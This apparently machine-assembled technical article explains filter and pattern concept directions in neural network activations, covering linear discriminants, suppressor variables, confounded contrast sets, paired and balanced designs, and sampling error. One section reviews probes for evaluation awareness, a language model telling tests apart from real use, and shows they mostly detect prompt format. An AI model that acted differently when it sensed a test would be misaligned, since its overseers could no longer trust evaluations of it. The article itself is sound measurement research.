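# Choosing between filter and pattern directions for a concept: decoding accuracy against interpretability

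## Two directions for one concept: filters and patterns

An activation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes at a chosen layer for one input. In a typical language model this vector has a few thousand entries, so each sentence the model processes corresponds to a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many human concepts can be represented approximately by a single direction in this space. For example, one direction can often separate most positive reviews from most negative ones. A vector that represents a concept in this way is called a concept direction. People use concept directions to detect the concept in new inputs, to explain what a network does, to remove the concept, or to steer the network's behaviour by adding the direction to its activations.

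There are two sensible ways to choose a vector for a concept. A filter is the set of weights for reading the concept from an activation most accurately. A pattern is the direction in which activations differ, on average, between examples with the concept and examples without it. The two vectors usually differ substantially. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, computed filters and patterns for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. The cosine between a good filter and the pattern was only 0.25 to 0.46, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 63 to 76 degrees.

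### Forward and backward models

The distinction comes from brain imaging, where the vector holds readings from electrodes or scanner voxels. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, compare two users of such recordings. A surgeon about to remove tissue needs to know where in the brain a function originates. An engineer building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs an accurate estimate of the patient's mental state, and hardly cares which electrodes it comes from. Researchers often trained a classifier, which suits the engineer, and then read its weights as the map the surgeon needs. A surgeon who trusted that map could remove tissue unrelated to the function and miss tissue involved in it.

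The mistake comes from confusing two kinds of model. A forward model expresses the data in terms of the concept:

$$x = a\,y + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the activation, measured from its average. The label $y$ is +½ for examples with the concept and −½ for examples without it (for two equally common classes), $a$ is the pattern, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that varies. In brain recordings $\varepsilon$ includes sensor noise. A trained network generally computes the same activation each time it receives the same input, so there the "noise" is almost entirely other content, such as topic, length, style or lighting. A backward model goes from the data to the concept:

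$$s = w \cdot x$$

The vector $w$ is the filter and $s$ is a score, high when the concept is probably present.

Each entry of $a$ shows how strongly, and with which sign, the concept appears in that coordinate. An entry of $w$ cannot be read this way, because the filter both amplifies the concept and cancels whatever else would disturb the score, and the weight alone does not show how much of it serves each purpose.

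Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, brought this vocabulary from brain data to neural networks with a method named PatternNet. Later papers on language models tend to call the filter a probe and the pattern a mean difference, while *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which studies vision networks, calls them decoding and encoding directions.

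### Both directions from one mean difference and one covariance

The filter and the pattern can both be computed from two quantities. Let $\Delta$ be the difference of means, which is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean activation without it. Let $\Sigma$ be the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary among examples that share a label.

The pattern is the easy one. Fit the forward model by least squares, and the problem splits into one small regression per coordinate, each with $y$ as its only predictor. With a two-valued label one unit apart, the slope in each coordinate is just the gap between the two class means there. So

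$$a = \Delta .$$

Each entry of the pattern does not depend on the other coordinates, so adding a coordinate to the data or dropping one leaves the remaining entries unchanged, whereas it can change the remaining entries of a filter.

To find the filter one first needs a measure of how well a direction reads the concept. For any direction $v$, the score $v\cdot x$ has a gap of $v\cdot\Delta$ between its class means and a variance of $v^\top\Sigma v$ within a class. The separation, written d′, is the gap divided by the within-class standard deviation:

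$$d'(v) = \frac{v\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

The filter is the $v$ that makes this as large as possible. Substitute $u = \Sigma^{1/2}v$, and the ratio becomes the length of the fixed vector $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta$ as projected onto the direction of $u$. A projection is longest when the two vectors line up, so $u \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta .$$

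This is the classical linear discriminant (LDA). Its separation is $\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}$. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (Das and Geisler, 2020) identifies this as the Mahalanobis distance between the two class means, which is the gap between them in units of the spread around them.

The separation translates into more familiar numbers when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. Put the threshold midway between the class means. Each mean then lies d′/2 standard deviations from it, so with equally common classes the share of correct decisions is

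$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d'/2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The other common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. It needs no threshold, and 0.5 is chance. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of one score, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}).$$

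Sadeghi and Becker note that under these Gaussian assumptions no other score, linear or not, reaches a higher AUROC than the filter. For classes with other distributions, the filter still has the largest d′ of any single direction, but the two formulas become approximations and a nonlinear detector may do better.

One can also get from the filter back to the pattern. Let $\pi$ be the share of examples with the concept. The covariance of the whole dataset, labels ignored, is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the classes: $\Sigma_x = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta\Delta^\top$. Multiply it by the filter:

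$$\Sigma_x\,\Sigma^{-1}\Delta = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\right)\Delta$$

The bracket is a single number, so the result points along $\Delta$. The data covariance times the filter gives the pattern.

Haufe and colleagues prove more generally that for any linear detector, good or bad, exactly one forward model has noise uncorrelated with the detector's score. Its pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, which measures how strongly each coordinate covaries with the score. Because the result holds even for bad detectors, converting the weights of an existing classifier yields the pattern of whatever that classifier extracts. This pattern is proportional to the difference of means for the plain discriminant, but not in general for a classifier with a penalty on its weights. With a very strong ridge penalty, for example, it is proportional to the difference of means multiplied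 by the data covariance. Someone who has the labelled examples can subtract the means directly instead of converting the weights.

No choice is needed when the noise is isotropic, meaning equally large in every direction and without correlations. $\Sigma$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so its inverse only rescales $\Delta$, and the filter and pattern point the same way. They also coincide whenever $\Delta$ lies along a principal axis of the noise. Noise that is uncorrelated but uneven across coordinates is a milder problem. Each weight is then the mean difference in that coordinate divided by the noise variance there, so the sizes of the weights are misleading, but a coordinate without the concept still has a weight of zero. The worst confusions arise only when the noise is correlated. Gramfort, Trachel and King's *Linear classifier on sensor data with plot patterns and filters*,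 a tutorial for the brain-data package MNE-Python, plots both vectors for magnetic and electrical recordings and notes that they look more alike in the magnetic ones, because the magnetic noise correlates less between sensors.

### A worked example with two channels

The standard illustration, from Haufe and colleagues, has only two channels, and every number in it can be checked by hand. Both classes are Gaussian. Their means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and they share the covariance

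$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference of means is (3, 0), so the pattern points along (1, 0). Channel 2 has the same distribution in both classes and on its own contains no information about the label. The determinant of $\Sigma$ is 0.063, and

$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 7.14 \\ 14.29 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

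The optimal detector gives channel 2 twice as much weight as channel 1, so a reader who took the weights to show where the concept is would place it mostly in channel 2, which has no trace of it. The conversion recovers the pattern's direction. With equally common classes, the top left entry of the data covariance is 3.27 instead of 1.02, and multiplying the covariance by the weights (1, 2) gives (2.67, 0).

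The pattern has a price, though, if one uses it as a detector:

| Direction used to score | Weights | d′ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | (1, 2) | 4.63 | 99.0% | 0.9995 |
| Pattern | (1, 0) | 2.97 | 93.1% | 0.982 |
| Channel 2 alone | (0, 1) | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |

In AUROC the gap looks negligible. In errors it is not: the pattern misclassifies nearly 7 examples in 100 and the filter about 1.

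Channel 2 gets a large weight because its noise helps predict the noise in channel 1. Within a class, the two channels have a correlation of −0.77, and the slope of channel 1's noise on channel 2's is −0.30/0.15 = −2. When channel 2 is 0.1 above its class mean, the best guess is therefore that noise has lowered channel 1 by 0.2. The weights (1, 2) correct for this by adding twice the reading of channel 2 to channel 1. The correction leaves the gap between the classes at 3 and cuts the variance around each class mean from 1.02 to 0.42, which accounts for the whole rise in d′.

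So the size of channel 2's weight reflects a difference in scale. Channel 2 carries a small, inverted copy of much of the noise in channel 1, and the copy has to be doubled to match that noise in size. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for two channels of which only the first carries the label. The ratio of the second weight to the first is $-c\,s_1/s_2$, where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two channels and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of that noise, so a quieter uninformative channel gets a larger weight. If channel 2 is recorded in units a tenth as large, every reading is ten times bigger and the weight drops from 2 to 0.2, but the detector makes the same decisions.

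### Distractors and suppressor variables

The filter here cancels a distractor, which is variation in the activations that is unrelated to the label but makes the label harder to decode. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a heartbeat that drowns out a brain signal. If one sensor picks up the signal plus the heartbeat and a second picks up only the heartbeat, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly. The filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

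A distractor can shape a filter more than the concept does. In a similar toy model from Kindermans and colleagues, the optimal weight vector has to be perpendicular to the distractor. Rotating the distractor therefore rotates the filter, while changing the signal's direction changes only the filter's length and sign. An analyst who inspected the direction of such a filter would learn about the distractor, such as a heartbeat, rather than the concept.

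The second sensor is a suppressor variable, a feature that has no association with the label but improves prediction because it lets the detector cancel a distractor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model predicts better if it corrects each reading for the patient's age, and age therefore gets a weight. Lighting or weather can play the same role in image classification. The stakes are higher in the paper's example of a hiring model with a large weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The weights alone cannot show whether the attribute sways the decision or the model is subtracting the attribute's influence from some other variable, which would make the output less dependent on it.

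A pattern's entry for a suppressor is zero because the suppressor's average is the same with and without the concept. In a network's activations, a suppressor can be any direction along which the two class means are equal, not just a single neuron, and a space of several thousand dimensions has many such directions.

### The claim under test

As a rule of thumb, then, filters are suited to detection and patterns to explanation. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) apply this rule to concept activation vectors, the concept directions that researchers use to test or change a trained network. These vectors usually come from a classifier's weights, but Pahde and colleagues argue for using patterns instead.

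In theory, no direction separates the classes better than the filter if the true covariance is known and new inputs resemble those used to fit it. In practice, the filter can perform worse because the covariance is estimated from a limited number of examples, and a distractor that the filter cancels may behave differently in new data.

The claim about explanation has less support. Haufe and colleagues tested it on simulated 64-channel recordings in which the signal made up 10% of the data, an overlapping distractor 60% and other noise the rest. Across 100 such datasets, the weights of three logistic-regression classifiers correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99. The classifiers also had large weights in a corner of the sensor grid that held only the distractor, and these recurred reliably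 enough across runs that they would have passed a significance test. The results are strong evidence that filters don't reliably show where a signal is, but weaker evidence that patterns do so in real data, because the simulated data followed the forward model by design.

Pahde and colleagues found a similar result in a real network, the image classifier VGG16, using three image datasets in which they controlled the concept, for instance by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions. At every convolutional layer, filters separated the examples better, but patterns lay closer to the "true" concept direction. They defined that direction as the change in activation between versions of an image with and without the concept. This definition favours patterns, because a pattern is also a difference between activations. The result still shows that a pattern from ordinary unpaired examples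 can approximate the effect of inserting the concept.

A pattern can explain what a network encodes, but it does not show what the network relies on. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction. A model that screens résumés, for example, may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. A pattern is computed only from activations and labels, so it would be the same vector if every later layer ignored the concept. Similarly, Haufe's surgeon cannot determine from a map of where a signal appears which tissue the patient can do without.

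A pattern leaves out suppressors because they don't differ between the two groups of examples. But the difference of means fully includes any confound (another concept that tends to occur with the target), because confounds do differ between the groups.

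## Collecting the examples: how a pattern absorbs correlated concepts

Suppose someone looks for a formality direction by comparing parliamentary speeches with chat logs. The difference of means will contain formality, but also politics, sentence length, transcript layout and anything else that differs on average between the two sources. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a diffusion language model. Researchers identified formality features by comparing formal with informal text, but those features carried subject-specific vocabulary. Steering toward formality produced loops of the phrase "president of the Senate" instead of formal reviews.

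### How a confound enters the difference of means

Two concepts are enough to show the effect. Let $c$ be the target concept, coded +1 or −1 with both values equally common, and let $k$ be a second concept with mean zero and variance one. Measured from its average, the activation is

$$x = c\,v + k\,u + \varepsilon .$$

Here $v$ is the direction in which the activation moves when the target changes and the second concept stays fixed. Someone looking for an explanation usually wants this direction. The vector $u$ is the corresponding direction for the second concept, and $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to either concept.

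Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $c$ and $k$ in the contrast set. Then $k$ averages $\rho$ among examples with the target and $-\rho$ among examples without it. The two class means are $v+\rho u$ and $-(v+\rho u)$, so

$$\Delta = 2(v + \rho u).$$

Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. Its size depends on both the length of $u$ and the correlation. If the second concept moves activations ten times as far as the target does, a correlation of 0.1 makes the two contribute equally to the pattern. Even a slight imbalance in a conspicuous feature, such as a text's language or layout, can therefore distort the pattern for a subtle target such as sincerity. Collecting more examples with the same correlation doesn't help, because a larger set reduces the sampling error in the means but doesn't change $2\rho u$.

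According to Fel and colleagues, the problem disappears if, in the examples used to estimate the direction, the target varies independently of the other concepts and of the noise. Pahde and colleagues count the signals of other concepts as part of the noise, which is harmless only if those concepts are independent of the label.

Changing the reference group is a tempting fix that achieves less than it appears to. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common fallback for cases without matched examples, which is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples with the concept. But the overall mean is itself a mixture of the two class means. If $\pi$ is the share of examples with the concept,

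$$\mu_+ - \big(\pi\mu_+ + (1-\pi)\mu_-\big) = (1-\pi)\,\Delta .$$

The result is the ordinary difference of means at a shorter length, with the confound in the same proportion as before.

The direction depends on which examples without the concept are used. *Steering Without Breaking* contrasts 5,000 sports articles with 5,000 business articles rather than with all other topics, so the resulting features represent sports as opposed to business. In a skin-cancer example, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (*Explaining Explainability*, 2024) first trained detectors for clinical features against random images and got accuracies of 50–65%. Accuracies rose to 60–75% when they instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

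### A case in which the filter is closer to the truth

The usual advice is to take the pattern when the direction itself matters. With a confounded contrast set this can be exactly wrong. Take $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 2)$, a correlation of 0.6, and noise with variance 0.25 in each coordinate. Let $k$ be Gaussian once $c$ is known, with mean ±0.6 and variance $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. Then

$$\Delta = (2,\ 2.4), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 + 0.64\cdot 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.81 \end{pmatrix}.$$

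The pattern lies 50° from $v$ and has more of the second concept in it than of the target. The filter is $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta = (8,\ 0.85)$, only 6° from $v$. It is also the better detector, by a margin that grows when the correlation changes:

| Direction | Angle from $v$ | AUROC at ρ = 0.6 (as collected) | AUROC at ρ = 0 | AUROC at ρ = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 6° | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
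| Pattern | 50° | 0.952 | 0.712 | 0.382 |
| $v$ itself | 0° | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The pattern appears to detect the concept fairly well on data like those it came from. When the two concepts are uncorrelated, it loses more than half of its advantage over chance, and if the correlation reverses, it ranks examples in the wrong order more often than not.

The filter escapes because the second concept varies a great deal within each class, so the filter divides that coordinate by a large variance. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the general result is

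$$w \;\propto\; v + \frac{\rho\sigma^2 - (1-\rho^2)\,(u\cdot v)}{\sigma^2 + (1-\rho^2)\,\lVert u\rVert^2}\;u .$$

The coefficient of $u$ in the pattern is $\rho$, which is 0.6 here. In the filter, it is 0.15/2.81, or about 0.05.

### When the filter is no better

By the same formula, the filter loses its advantage as $\rho$ approaches 1. The second concept then hardly varies among examples with the same label, the terms containing $1-\rho^2$ vanish, and the coefficient rises to $\rho$. In the example, the filter is 24° from $v$ at a correlation of 0.9 and 56° at 0.99. At a correlation of 1, the filter and the pattern are the same direction, 63° from $v$. Both separate the collected examples almost perfectly, but their AUROC drops to 0.63 on examples where the concepts are no longer correlated.

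*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) documents this situation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually look for it by training a linear detector to separate benchmark questions from real user prompts. Benchmark questions come in rigid templates and user prompts mostly don't, so format and label are nearly the same variable. A logistic-regression detector, which is a filter, flagged 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the user prompts. Devbunova then had another language model rewrite user prompts as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the detector flagged 94.5% of those. It flagged none of a set of evaluation items written as conversation. Rewriting the user prompts in an academic tone, without a template, had almost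 no effect, so the detector was responding to the template.

The other limit arises when $u$ and $v$ overlap. As Fel and colleagues point out, the term with $u\cdot v$ then pushes the filter away from the shared component to cancel the second concept. We can see this by changing only $u$ in the example to $(1.6, 1.2)$, which has the same length but lies 37° from $v$. At a correlation of 0.6, the pattern is 20° from $v$, and the filter is 37° from $v$ on the opposite side. At a correlation of zero, the pattern matches the direction of $v$ exactly and the filter is off by 49°, but the filter still detects the concept far better, with an AUROC of 0.963 against the pattern's 0.801.

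So whether a filter or a pattern is closer to the truth depends on $u$ and $v$, which nobody knows in advance. Switching from one to the other does not fix a confounded contrast set.

### Topics, faces and abstentions

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confound. For each of ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they built one set of examples with the concept's natural mix of topics and another of equal size with about 90% of examples from a single topic cluster. They computed the direction by subtracting the average of all the concepts' means from the target concept's mean, which is again a difference of means up to length. With the skewed examples, the direction's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score on the benchmark fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The score runs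 from 0 to 2 and combines expression of the concept, instruction-following and fluency.

When Xenos and colleagues used the topic labels to subtract the topic component from the direction, the score went back up to 0.583. The drop therefore came from the topic, not from the skewed set being less varied, which could also have lowered the score.

Confounds also arise naturally. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) computed patterns for 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Attributes that often occur together, such as beards and neckties, had similar patterns, while attributes that rarely do had patterns pointing in roughly opposite directions. When the researchers added the necktie pattern inside an image generator, the people in the sample pictures gained moustaches and glasses as well as neckties.

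Nicolson and colleagues found the same thing with classifier weights, using synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. When red and triangular always occurred together, their concept vectors were almost as similar as repeated estimates of a single concept's vector. Even when every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the vector for red pointed partly away from the vectors for blue and green, since an element can have only one colour. One could fairly read that vector as "red and not blue or green".

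In that experiment, however, Nicolson and colleagues trained each network on the same kind of correlated pictures, so the network may not have learned to represent red and triangular separately. Better examples can fix the problem when the network keeps two concepts apart and only the contrast set mixes them, but no choice of examples can separate concepts that the network has merged.

A labelling rule can also create a confound. Sadeghi and Becker needed a direction for "unknown", meaning that the model cannot reach the right answer to a factual question. They asked three models 4,000 questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and collected the most likely answer and five random samples for each question. They labelled a question unknown if none of the six answers was correct. The models declined to answer most of the questions, so abstentions made up 82% of the unknown class in LLaMA,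 92% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma, and wrong answers made up the rest.

A class mean is the weighted average of its subgroups' means. For LLaMA, then,

$$\Delta = 0.82\,(m_{\text{abstain}} - m_{\text{known}}) + 0.18\,(m_{\text{wrong}} - m_{\text{known}}),$$

where each $m$ is the mean activation for one group of questions. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge what follows: the direction mainly separates questions the model will decline from questions it will get right. That makes it a reasonable direction for abstention and a doubtful one for ignorance. A reader who wants to catch confident mistakes needs the second term alone, and Sadeghi and Becker did not estimate a direction from wrong answers only. Such a direction looks feasible, since even Qwen, the model with the fewest, gave more than 200 wrong answers to questions in the unknown class.

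The boundary between known and unknown questions is also imprecise. If a model would answer a question correctly one time in twenty, five samples will all miss the correct answer 77% of the time, and the question can then end up in the unknown class.

### Paired examples

The most direct remedy is to build the contrast set from pairs that differ only in the target concept. Whatever the two members of a pair share appears once in each class and cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other. This removes even shared properties that nobody thought to name, which no other remedy can guarantee. The calculation stays the same, because the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference of the two class means. Fel and colleagues, for instance, used images of the same birds against both land and water to get a direction for the background.

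*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach to the problem Devbunova studied. It uses 16 pairs of prompts matched on underlying task, style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt reads as a user's request for help and the other refers to a benchmark or test. This matching rules out the template as an explanation, but the direction may still represent only the mention of testing, which is narrower than a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

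When a dataset already contains several answers to each question, forming pairs takes almost no extra work. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) contrasts alternatives within each question, then averages over questions with equal weight so that a question with many candidate answers doesn't dominate. For an unpaired set of film reviews, it uses class means instead.

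The two halves of a pair should differ only in the target concept, because the direction will absorb any other consistent difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives a sample sentiment pair in which one speaker is happy because it is sunny and the other is not happy because it is raining. The weather and the presence of the word "not" change along with the sentiment, so a hundred pairs written to that formula would give a direction that also encodes rain and negation. According to the same paper, many researchers prefer multiple-choice questions, which are easier to make symmetrical. The designer must then shuffle which letter marks the target behaviour, or the letter becomes a confound.

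Using pairs assumes that the edit moves every activation by the same vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that the mean difference recovers that vector in this idealised setting, while other ways of summarising the pairs often fail. One popular alternative takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction in which they vary most, so it can miss a shift that is the same in every pair. In a real network the shift depends on the input, and the mean difference gives the average shift.

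Some concepts don't allow matched pairs. For example, nobody can edit a factual question to change whether a model knows the answer while keeping everything else about the question the same. For concepts with fuzzy boundaries, too much matching removes part of the concept along with the confound. Vocabulary is arguably part of formality, so pairs that hold every word choice fixed would leave some of the formality out. The person who needs the direction has to decide what the concept includes.

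### Balanced and crossed sets

If pairs are out of reach, the next option is to make the second concept equally common in both classes, which sets $\rho$ to zero. In a crossed design, every combination of target and confound appears in equal numbers. Devbunova's remedy is of this kind, with evaluation and ordinary use each appearing in both template and free-form versions. A pattern from such a set is the average of two differences of means, one computed within each format:

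$$\Delta = \tfrac12\big[(m_{\text{eval, template}} - m_{\text{use, template}}) + (m_{\text{eval, free}} - m_{\text{use, free}})\big].$$

The effect of format cancels inside each bracket. Comparing the two brackets is worth the small effort, because if they point in very different directions, no single vector describes the concept in both formats.

Devbunova trained a detector on the crossed data rather than computing a pattern. It flagged 7.2% of the user prompts in template form, down from 94.5%, and all of the conversational evaluation items. However, those figures come from held-out examples of the same four groups. The design also crosses format but not source, since every user prompt, rewritten or not, comes from a single collection, ShareGPT, and every evaluation item comes from somewhere else. The detector could have reached the same accuracy by recognising ShareGPT prompts. It also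 classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, which would be surprising if it detected a general sense of being tested.

Rewritten examples also need checking for traces of the rewriting. Some of Devbunova's first rewrites contained filled-in answers, and the original detector flagged only 55–70% of them. Cleaning them up raised the rate to 94–95%, so the artefact had hidden part of the format effect. The benchmark questions were also longer than the user prompts, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so Devbunova sampled the user prompts to give both groups about the same distribution of lengths.

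Balancing discards data. Suppose the target and a two-valued confound are each present in half of the examples. At a correlation of 0.6, the four combinations hold 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% of the set, and cutting each to the size of the smallest keeps 40% of the examples. The share kept at a correlation of $\rho$ is $1-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves a tenth. The number of combinations also doubles with each further two-valued confound, reaching 64 for a target and five confounds. At a correlation of 1, two of the four combinations are empty, and someone has to write new examples to fill them, as Devbunova did.

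### Regressing on several labels at once

A pattern is already a regression of the activations on one label. Adding labels for other concepts turns it into a joint regression, whose coefficient for the target is a controlled pattern. In the two-concept model, least squares in effect uses only the part of the target that the second concept does not predict, $c - \rho k$. The covariance of the activation with that part is

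$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,\ c-\rho k) = (1-\rho^2)\,v + (\rho-\rho)\,u = (1-\rho^2)\,v .$$

Dividing by the variance of $c-\rho k$, which is also $1-\rho^2$, leaves $v$. The regression recovers $v$ exactly, even when $u$ and $v$ overlap and the filter gives the wrong direction.

Joint regression keeps every example and handles graded properties such as length, which are awkward to balance. It also gives more precise estimates than balancing. At a correlation of 0.6, its estimate is as precise as one from an uncorrelated set 64% as large, compared with 40% for balancing. At 0.9, the figures are 19% and 10%. At 0.99, the figure for joint regression is 2%, and at 1 it has no unique answer.

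The regression needs a label for every named concept on every example, and it doesn't control for concepts that aren't labeled. It also assumes that the concepts' effects on activations are additive. If formality moved activations one way in e-mails and another way in speeches, the regression would return an average of the two effects, weighted toward whichever kind of text had the more even mix of formal and informal examples.

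Erogullari and colleagues use their attribute labels differently, starting from the separate patterns and adding a penalty that pushes them all toward right angles with one another. In their sample pictures, the adjusted necktie direction adds a necktie with much less of the moustache and glasses. A moderate penalty made the directions perpendicular and slightly raised the average AUROC, but a very strong one sharply reduced that average.

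The method assumes that the network's true directions are perpendicular, and the penalty cannot establish that they are. Even if the assumption holds, the perpendicular directions it produces can still be wrong. In the first worked example, $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, but rotating the two concepts' patterns apart by equal amounts until they are also perpendicular would leave each one 17° from its true direction. A high AUROC on the original data is weak evidence that a direction is correct, since the pattern in that example scored 0.952 while pointing 50° away from $v$. When labels for both concepts are available, joint regression is the more principled choice.

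Xenos and colleagues propose a method for when the confound is unlabelled. It compares the spread of activations in the target class with their spread in a range of other classes, keeps the directions in which the target class spreads more, and projects the difference of means onto them. On the topic-skewed data, this cut the direction's cosine with the topic from 0.849 to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543, close to the 0.583 obtained with topic labels. The method needs examples of several other concepts and has two settings, which Xenos and colleagues tuned for each concept in their main comparison. It also depends on the confound appearing in the other classes, because it can't distinguish a topic that occurs only in the target's examples from the target itself.

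## Estimating the direction from limited data

The formulas so far use the true class means and covariance. In practice, we estimate both from a few dozen to a few thousand activations with thousands of entries each, and having so little data usually degrades filters more than patterns.

Computing a difference of means requires two averages and no covariance. Converting a trained filter into a pattern requires only the product of the data covariance and the filter, which can be computed from the activations and the filter's scores without building the covariance matrix. Computing the filter requires the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. For activations with 4,096 entries, this covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct values, and its estimate has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

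### Sampling error in a pattern

The average of $n$ independent examples has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$ in a coordinate whose own variance is $\sigma^2$. Adding this up over both classes and all coordinates gives the expected squared error of the estimated difference of means, $\hat\Delta$:

$$E\,\lVert\hat\Delta-\Delta\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

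Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of examples with and without the concept, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total within-class variance. If that variance is spread over many directions, the error is almost perpendicular to $\Delta$, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the cosine between the estimate and the truth:

$$\cos(\hat\Delta,\Delta)\approx\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)\,(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)}}$$

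Take 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with a variance of 1 each, and a true gap of length 8:

| Examples per class | Cosine with the true pattern | Angle | AUROC on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 74° | 0.936 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 58° | 0.999 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 39° | above 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 20° | above 0.9999 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 9° | above 0.9999 |

With 50 examples per class, the estimated pattern is 58° from the true direction but still ranks new examples almost perfectly. The error is spread over thousands of directions, so it only reduces the separation between classes from 8 to 4.2, and 4.2 is more than enough for detection. A high AUROC on new examples is therefore poor evidence that a pattern is close to the true direction, even when the contrast set has no confounds.

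Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and estimation error is largest along the directions with the most variance. A small sample therefore tends to shift the pattern toward the strongest distractors. If text length is one of them, and the positive reviews in a set of forty happen to be longer, the pattern will include length. This chance confound shrinks as the sample grows, unlike the confounds in the previous section.

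Extra examples of only one class help little, because most of the error comes from the smaller class. In the example above, 50 examples with the concept and 5,000 without it give a cosine of 0.66, whereas the same total split evenly gives 0.98. Matched pairs help a great deal. If the two activations in a pair have a correlation of 0.9 in every coordinate, their difference has a tenth of the variance it would have for unrelated examples. Fifty such pairs therefore estimate the direction as accurately as 500 unpaired examples per class, with a cosine of 0.89 instead of the 0.53 given by 50 unpaired examples per class.

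### Rescaling the coordinates

Multiplying one coordinate of every activation by $\gamma$ scales the gap between the class means in that coordinate, and therefore the pattern's entry, by $\gamma$. An unpenalised filter's entry is divided by $\gamma$, so every score stays the same, as in the two-channel example. Pahde and colleagues prove the pattern result, and prove the filter result for logistic regression.

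Rescaling a coordinate can greatly change the angle between the filter and the pattern. For example, if the pattern is (1, 1) and the noise is uncorrelated with variance 1 in each coordinate, the filter points the same way as the pattern. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 changes the pattern to (10, 1) and makes the filter proportional to (0.1, 1), so the two are 79° apart. The angle between a filter and a pattern therefore means little unless the units of the coordinates are given.

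In their main text, Pahde and colleagues call the pattern invariant under feature scaling, but their appendix shows that it scales with the features. The mistake is easy to miss in their demonstration because the concept lies along the x-axis, and stretching that axis by a factor of 1,000 doesn't change the pattern's direction. The pattern moves with the data, so after any rescaling it still runs from one class mean to the other, while the filter generally doesn't.

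Their test on the last convolutional layer of VGG16 supports a more limited claim. Scaling the features brought filters closer to the true concept direction, but patterns were closer than filters under every type of preprocessing they tried. They attribute this to the pattern in their formula being a covariance, which depends on scale, unlike a correlation.

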